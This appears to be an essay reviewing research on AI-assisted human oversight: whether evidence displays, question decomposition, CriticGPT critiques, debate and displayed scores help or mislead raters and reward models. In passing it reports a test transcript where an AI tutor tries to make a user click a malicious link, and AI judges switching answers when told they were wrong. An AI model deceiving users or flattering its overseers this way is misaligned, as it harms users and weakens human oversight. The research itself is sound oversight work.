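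|---|---|---|---|
| 46 questions the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (6 to 29) |
| 76 questions the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (−2 to 13) |

Only the first gain is significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, and report that people adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time when the AI's main answer was wrong. But it isn't over-reliance by the fact-checking study's definition, because people did no worse on these questions than without help. The AI's second suggestion was sometimes correct in these cases. The two confidence intervals also overlap, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that the display helped more when the AI was right.

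Suggestions seemed most useful when they were easy to check. With a long story, people could use a proposed answer to decide what to look for in the text. Suggestions did more harm on questions about humor, where people may have had better intuitions than the AI, and on tedious logic problems, where people could avoid the work by accepting a wrong suggestion. People also tended to favor the first answer listed, even when the second was correct.

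### Splitting a question into parts

For the second kind of assistance, GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, about nine on average, and answered them. If its confidence on a part was below 80%, which happened with one part in five, it passed that part to a person. It then combined all the answers into a final one. In the table, the results for people are based on majority votes, and the three deception datasets are added together.

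| Type of question | Number | Unassisted people | Question split into parts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 11 | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Logic and language puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Deception transcripts | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |
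| All | 122 | 35% | 30% | 38% |

The gain on long stories is weak evidence about the value of human help, since people received only about one part in 200 and the result just matches the AI's own score. Web research is better evidence, because people handled nearly half of the parts and the combined answers beat both people and the AI working alone. These questions often require several separate facts, such as who won an election in the year a politician was born, and people can look up each fact independently. But the improvement over unassisted people was only two questions out of 20.

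Splitting a task into parts failed when the answer depended on considering everything together. On the science questions, the AI sometimes answered every part with high confidence and passed none to a person, but the final answer was wrong.

In one deception transcript, an AI tutor tried to make a user click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini broke the transcript down into ten questions about gardening, so nobody considered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. All 17 final answers on deception were wrong, although guessing on a yes-or-no question would usually be right about half the time. This looks like a failure of the procedure rather than of people's judgment.

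### Critiques for people who review code

A critique points out possible flaws in an answer rather than supplying facts or a rating. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, an Alignment Forum post about early OpenAI research, describes AI critiques of text summaries as a little helpful to evaluators.

OpenAI later applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in ChatGPT's code. To create test cases with known answers, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs. Other programmers then reviewed code either from scratch or starting from a critique CriticGPT had written.

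Raters who started from a CriticGPT critique missed fewer serious problems than raters who worked alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT by itself, but reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. They mostly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. So they mainly filtered out false alarms, which is useful but won't catch problems that CriticGPT missed.

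The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with the critique substantially lowered its rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the assisted ratings, and they warn that critics may introduce consistent biases, which could make training worse.

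OpenAI's later experience was that finding more bugs doesn't make a reviewer useful if people stop reading its comments. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical deployment. Their newer code reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. They accept that it will miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, and aim for comments with a high value of

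P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves 30 − 10 − 2.5 = 17.5 minutes on average. A comment with a 20% chance loses two minutes on average (12 − 10 − 4 = −2), so the reviewer should leave it out.

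Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. They found many comments worth acting on, but this figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Similarly, an assistant that shows raters only problems can still convey a verdict, because a rater can read an empty list as approval.

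### Arguments for both sides

In debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. The hope is that each side will expose the other's errors. Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser assigned to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. People who read a debate went from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, while people who had a conversation with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the debate group ended only moderately better than guessing. The percentages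 imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other. With groups that small, the nine-point gap in final accuracy could be due to chance.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of COVID-19 claims, found a similar pattern, with a gain of 6.9 points from debate and a loss of 1.3 points from a single adviser. But that adviser had to defend a falsehood half the time, which made it much less reliable than most assistants a developer would use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes its own comparison without forcing an adviser to defend falsehoods.

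Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a more realistic situation, in which the AI is usually right. They told 192 people that it was usually right, then asked each of them four difficult questions, three of which the AI would get right. Everyone could question the AI, and half read its arguments for both answers first. Afterwards, people were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have got by always accepting the AI's answer.

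People who read both arguments were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for those who didn't, but the difference wasn't significant. Reading the arguments did help when the AI was wrong, probably because it made people trust the AI less in general. The odds they gave the AI's answer rose about threefold during the session, compared with fivefold among people who hadn't read the arguments. Trusting the AI less improves accuracy when the AI is wrong but reduces accuracy when it is right. The study found no sign that the arguments made people better at telling the AI's correct answers from its errors.

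Raters in the fact-checking study were least accurate when they saw two opposing outputs. This display contained twice as much text as any other, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, so many raters may have ignored the outputs. Another likely reason for the low accuracy is that raters could search the web themselves. In the earlier research that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped people when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. It was less consistently useful when the judge had the same information.

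### Withholding a verdict or supplying facts

The evidence display may have succeeded because the quotes helped raters, or simply because raters avoided the harm of seeing the AI's verdict. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because no group saw both the quotes and the verdict without also seeing the AI's reasoning.

People who saw only search results didn't see a verdict either, and they did no better than people without help, so withholding the verdict can't be the whole explanation. The selected quotes made the difference. That would also explain why practiced raters gained nothing from the quotes, since people who have learned to find good sources need less help. Conversely, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many errors in earlier experiments with a single adviser to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

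The harm seems to come from the AI's conclusions. On items the AI got wrong, raters were 64% accurate when they saw evidence without the AI's reasoning and judgment, and about 45% accurate when they saw the same kind of evidence with them. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who read an AI's long answer and then researched the question online became more confident in the answer, even when it was wrong. Access to facts may therefore help less once people know which conclusion the facts are supposed to support.

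Evidence can still help when it comes with a verdict. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gave recommendations, with precise citations, on whether court cases met legal requirements. People reviewed cases more accurately and efficiently with it. They sometimes relied on it too much, but still caught most of its mistakes. A recommendation that cites an exact passage is quick to check, whereas a claim about the world may require several searches.

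Quotes can also reveal the AI's verdict when it isn't shown to the rater. The AI chose the quotes while working toward a judgment, so a rater who reads three quotes contradicting a sentence can guess what the AI concluded. Jain and colleagues sorted the items by whether the AI's final judgment was right, not by whether the quotes were relevant and true. On some items that the AI got wrong, it may have found the right quotes but misread them, which would explain why the evidence did no harm there.

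A direct test would be to give every rater the same quotes and show a one-word verdict to only half the raters. Raters could also be shown quotes from runs where the AI reached the opposite judgment, which the researchers already had from preparing the two opposing outputs. If raters did worse with quotes from the runs where the AI was wrong, even without seeing a verdict, hiding the verdict wouldn't be enough to protect them from the AI's mistakes.

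## Whether a display improves the judgment or replaces it

Hiding an AI's verdict makes sense if developers want raters to judge for themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had the opposite aim in the delivery game, where they displayed scores to steer people's choices. Their argument for steering has four steps:

- The training method assumes a rule that links what people want to what they choose.
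- People depart from that rule.
- A display can narrow the gap without changing what people want.
- The algorithm will therefore learn a better approximation of what people want.

### The case for steering

The first step holds for every method that learns from comparisons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, points out that developers usually also make the stronger assumption that different raters, wordings and screens would all reveal the same preferences, so one label per pair is enough. If that were true, it wouldn't matter what a rating tool displayed.

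People depart from the rules. In the delivery game's control groups, only 49% to 60% of answers matched a strict partial-return rule, and even a better rule would not match every answer.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest a gentler form of steering, in which a developer deliberately collects answers under two rules, partial return and regret. In a lottery, judging by partial return ranks winning above losing, while judging by regret counts buying the ticket as a bad decision. An algorithm given both kinds of answer, labeled by rule, can learn more than it could from either alone.

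It is harder to test whether a display changes what people want. The researchers taught everyone the point values in the delivery game, so raters valued a coin at one point because the instructions told them to, and the display repeated values they had already accepted. Someone who compares two chatbot answers about grief brings their own values. A displayed score might change how they apply those values or change the values themselves, and the resulting label wouldn't show which had happened.

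Even if a display narrows the gap between raters' answers and the rule, the learned reward may not improve. Training raters to use partial return narrowed that gap but led to worse agents, because too few of the routes ended early.

A practical argument for steering is that developers can't avoid it. Every rater has to answer some question, and changing one sentence shifted answers in the delivery game. But a question like "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" sets one standard for every pair and leaves the rater to apply it, while a score beside each path also shows the rater the answer.

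### When the score comes from earlier ratings

A real project would have to estimate the scores it displays, and the obvious source is a reward model trained on the ratings collected so far. Those ratings would then influence the next ones.

For example, suppose 70% of unassisted raters prefer answer A to answer B. A developer collects five labels, trains a model on them and shows the model's prediction to the next group of raters. Two-thirds of this group copy the prediction and the rest judge for themselves. If most of the first five labels were for A, A's share of the new labels rises to 90%. But there is a 16% chance that most of the first five were for B. Then only 23% of the new labels are for A, and the next model will predict B again.

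More labels will correct the mistake only if few enough people copy. If a share c of raters copy a display that favors B, A receives

share for A = 0.7 × (1 − c)

This is a majority only if c is below about 29%. Above that, additional ratings make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

A real reward model learns from thousands of other pairs, so it may predict the majority's choice better than one rater does. But in that case the developer could use the prediction without asking a rater. Showing the prediction to a rater helps only if the rater checks it, and the developer can't tell from the label whether the rater did.

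### Whether there is a settled preference to preserve

Steering is supposed to change how people express a preference, which assumes that they have one. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings are non-attitudes, meaning answers people give without holding an opinion. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when people were asked the same political question months apart, many gave answers that had little relation to each other. Other ratings are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

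Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They labeled 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. In one of the constructed-preference cases, a person scored a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person was thinking about.

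These figures cover only ratings already selected for inconsistency, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are empty. The classification also depends partly on the item. Ghafouri and colleagues count inconsistent ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes because there is little in a greeting to have an opinion about, not because they know what the rater was thinking.

Most raters in the PluriHarms dataset were fairly consistent. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the 281 pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. The less consistent raters gave lower harm scores, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a systematic bias. The scale may explain part of the difference, since someone who scores almost every request above 90 has little room to be inconsistent.

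Neither dataset compared ratings with and without a display, so they can't show how much a display would change people's ratings. They do suggest that the effect should depend on the item. If a rater has no view, a displayed score supplies the answer, and an option to report no preference would be more informative. If the rater constructs a preference while judging, a display noting that a reply is balanced but avoids the question could help them consider both features each time.

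Wu tested whether raters would notice if a screen misreported their own choice. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After ten of the comparisons, a new page presented one answer as the worker's choice and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. Workers pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

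One person chose an answer that explained Lucifer's link to the morning star through the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% probably overstates how completely people were fooled. Sixty-nine explanations matched the answer the person had chosen, 42 matched the swapped one, and 71 were too vague to classify. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

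The experiment suggests that developers can't count on raters to correct mistakes when a tool shows them a record of their own choices, such as a running total or a summary of what a model has learned from them. A tool that kept both answers on the screen would probably make mistakes easier to notice, since Wu's page showed only one. The experiment doesn't show that 91% of preferences are unreal or that a display would have changed them, because the swap came after each choice and nobody chose again.

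A false record might also change a rater's later answers. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people chose between photographs of faces, and swapping their choices influenced what they chose later. Wu didn't test whether this happens with chatbot answers.

Replacing people with AI judges wouldn't remove the problem. Wu told 13 AI models that the answer they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider. The median model switched to that answer 91% of the time.

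### The case for independent judgments

The main argument against steering is that people's mistakes can cancel out if they judge separately. The mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this in 1785 for a group voting between two options, one of them correct. If the members are all equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, and their errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021).

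For five raters who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If all five raters copy a display that is right 75% of the time, each rater's accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to 75% because all five votes now match the display. The table shows what happens if each rater sometimes copies and otherwise judges independently.

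| Chance that a rater copies | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 83.7% |
| 25% | 71.3% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 78.9% |
| 75% | 73.8% | 75.7% |
| 100% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

A developer who tested raters one at a time would conclude that the display helped. But the same AI can make the group more accurate if the raters don't see its answer. If the developer uses the raters' majority answer when they vote 5–0 or 4–1, and the AI's answer when they split 3–2, accuracy rises to 86%. This assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the raters' errors.

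Copying also makes agreement between raters weaker evidence that they are right. Five independent raters who are each 70% accurate all agree only 17% of the time, but when they do, they are right almost 99% of the time. If they all copy a display that is 75% accurate, they always agree but are right only 75% of the time.

Some disagreement is therefore a good sign. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers should disagree. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of questions. The same arithmetic applies to human raters, so if they disagree much less often than their accuracy predicts, they may share a source of error, or the items may just be easy.

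Showing each rater a prediction from a different AI model may not keep their judgments independent, because different models tend to make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. If three models have equally large errors with that correlation, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

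The correlation arises partly because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had copied the other. Spiro also looked for AI influence on 179 questions that people were already forecasting when ChatGPT appeared. Their forecasts didn't detectably move toward the models' errors, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated.

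### When a shared display helps the group

Unassisted raters aren't fully independent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even voters who never influence one another can make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and working conditions. Two raters who read the same misleading paragraph may both believe it. The 84% in the example is therefore optimistic, and the baseline for judging a display has to be a group whose errors already overlap.

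*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison with 336 medical trainees who were new to reading lung scans. The trainees attended a workshop, then classified 30 scans as cancerous or benign. Some saw an AI's predictions during the workshop, some during the task, some during both and some during neither. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans. The researchers then combined the trainees' answers into simulated three-person committees.

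| When trainees saw the AI's predictions | One trainee | Majority of three | Majority of three if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Task only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Seeing predictions during the task improved both individuals and committees. It also left committees about 2 points below the result expected from independent errors, rather than about 5. Without help, trainees apparently got many of the same scans wrong, and the AI corrected some of these shared mistakes. Trainees who saw predictions only in the workshop also improved individually, but their errors overlapped slightly more than those of trainees who never saw the AI. Developers who train raters with AI-labeled examples could see the same increase in overlap once the labels are removed.

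Trainees who saw predictions only during the task were right 77% of the time when the AI was right and 67% of the time when it was wrong, so they didn't simply copy it. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, had shown that deferring to an opinion leader can make individuals more accurate without making their votes statistically dependent. For example, a rater who accepts 80% of a display's correct answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones would be right 80% of the time whether or not the display is right, so the display's mistakes wouldn't make raters more likely to be wrong at the same time.

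The fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues were much further from this balance. When they saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgment, they were right 86% of the time if the AI was right and about 45% if it was wrong. If their errors were otherwise independent and the items equally difficult, a majority of five would be right 98% of the time when the AI was right and 41% when it was wrong. With evidence alone, the same calculation gives 94% when the AI was right and 75% when it was wrong. When a display pushes individual accuracy below 50% on the AI's errors, adding more raters makes the group less likely to catch them.

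The medical result is limited because the AI made only five errors and the reported figures don't show how well unassisted trainees did on those scans. If the AI failed on scans that people find easy, its advice would have been easier than usual to reject. The trainees who saw the AI's advice during the task also did slightly worse as committees than the AI alone, which was right 83.3% of the time.

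### What extra agreement teaches a reward model

Many preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so no majority vote is possible. A reward model still combines the raters' judgments by learning from many pairs, and it learns wider score gaps when raters agree more. If a display raises the share of raters who choose A over B from 70% to 90%, the best-fitting gap grows from ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, although most raters prefer A in both cases.

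The larger gap can reverse the model's prediction for two answers that no rater compared. If 80% of unassisted raters prefer a third answer, C, to B, C's score is 1.39 above B's. Without the display, A's score is 0.85 above B's, so the model predicts that 63% of people would prefer C to A. With the display, A's score is 2.20 above B's, and the model predicts that 69% would prefer A to C.

The gap also affects how much the language model changes. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behavior. If β is the strength of that penalty, ideal training gives

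new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(gap/β)

With β = 0.5, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by about 5, and a gap of 2.20 multiplies them by 81.

The larger gap may be justified. If most of the 30% who chose B had overlooked an error in it, and the display pointed out the error, 90% could be closer to the share of careful raters who would choose A. If the 30% had good reasons for choosing B, the display removed much of a real disagreement from the labels. The reward model receives the same labels in both cases.

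Wu's experiments with reward models show why a standard accuracy test can miss a change in the score gap. Wu trained two models on 160,800 human comparisons after randomly reversing some of the labels, then tested them on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels. Reversing 10% of the training labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. But reversing about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap, and reversing about 33% halved the larger model's.

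Randomly reversing labels weakens a majority long before overturning it. If 70% of raters prefer A and 30% of the labels are reversed, 58% of the labels still favor A. The log-odds in favor of A fall from 0.85 to 0.32, but a test that checks only which answer leads will detect little of this change.

The weaker models were also worse at selecting answers. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 responses and had each reward model select the response it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. The model trained with half its labels reversed selected responses that were no better than random ones, although its own scores for them still rose as it had more responses to choose from.

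A display that increases agreement makes the gaps larger, while random reversals make them smaller. Wu's results therefore can't show how much harm such a display would cause, but an accuracy test could miss its effect for the same reason.

Errors on close comparisons may matter most. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. Wu suggests that outside influence is also strongest on close comparisons, but the evidence comes from AI judges. Nobody has tested whether displays also influence people most on close comparisons.

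### The same influence in three roles

Condorcet's theorem needs a correct answer, which many ratings don't have. For those ratings, whether a display's influence is acceptable depends on why the developer asked people at all. Coyne distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence or exercise authority. The table gives Coyne's example tasks, and its last column applies the distinction to a screen that shows, beside each chatbot answer, a model's estimate that the answer is 85% likely to be acceptable.

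| Role of the raters | Example task | Effect of showing 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Choosing an excited or a neutral tone | Useful if it predicts what the designers would choose |
| Supply evidence about a fact | Checking a medication dosage | Useful if raters still check the dosage themselves |
| Supply evidence about a community's views | Judging whether words from popular songs are offensive | Distorts the views the developer wants to measure |
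| Exercise authority | Deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won an election | Pushes raters toward a decision they are supposed to make independently |

Designers who want raters to apply a company style guide can show them an AI model's prediction of the company's answer, much as they might give them worked examples. The designers can also overrule a rater who gets it wrong. The main danger is that raters will copy the prediction where it doesn't match what the designers want, and nobody will notice the error.

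When the question is factual, a quote from a medical reference would help the rater more than a bare 85%, because the rater can compare the chatbot's answer with the quote.

When the raters represent a community, the result is the percentage who gave each answer. If 70% of the community finds a phrase acceptable but a display raises the figure among raters to 90%, the survey is wrong, even though the majority answer is the same. Coyne recommends keeping these percentages instead of reducing them to the majority answer.

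Raters with authority resemble a small legislature, in that their decisions count because they represent the public, whether or not an independent standard proves them right. They can still receive information, as jurors do, so a display could explain the consequences of each option, but showing them the developer's preferred verdict would be incompatible with their role. Coyne argues that raters can't both have authority and extend the designers' judgment, because selecting, training or overruling them to match the designers removes the independence that gives them authority.

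Whether to tell raters what a model will learn from their answers also depends on their role. If raters are asked to report a fact, thinking about the effect on the model can distract them or encourage strategic answers. That effect is exactly what raters should consider when their job is to decide how the model behaves. Coyne says it is natural to ask raters in this second role what a system should be able to produce.

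Problems arise when the screen gives raters a different role from the one the developer claims they have. A company might recruit a representative group, steer its ratings with the company's own scores and then announce that the public had chosen the chatbot's behavior. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which responsibility seems to pass to the raters while the designers keep most of the control.

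Many rating tasks also mix the roles. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't make clear whether raters should apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. An overall score shown beside such a question would influence all three judgments. Coyne recommends separating them. A developer could then show sources for the question about truth and leave raters to judge offensiveness unaided.
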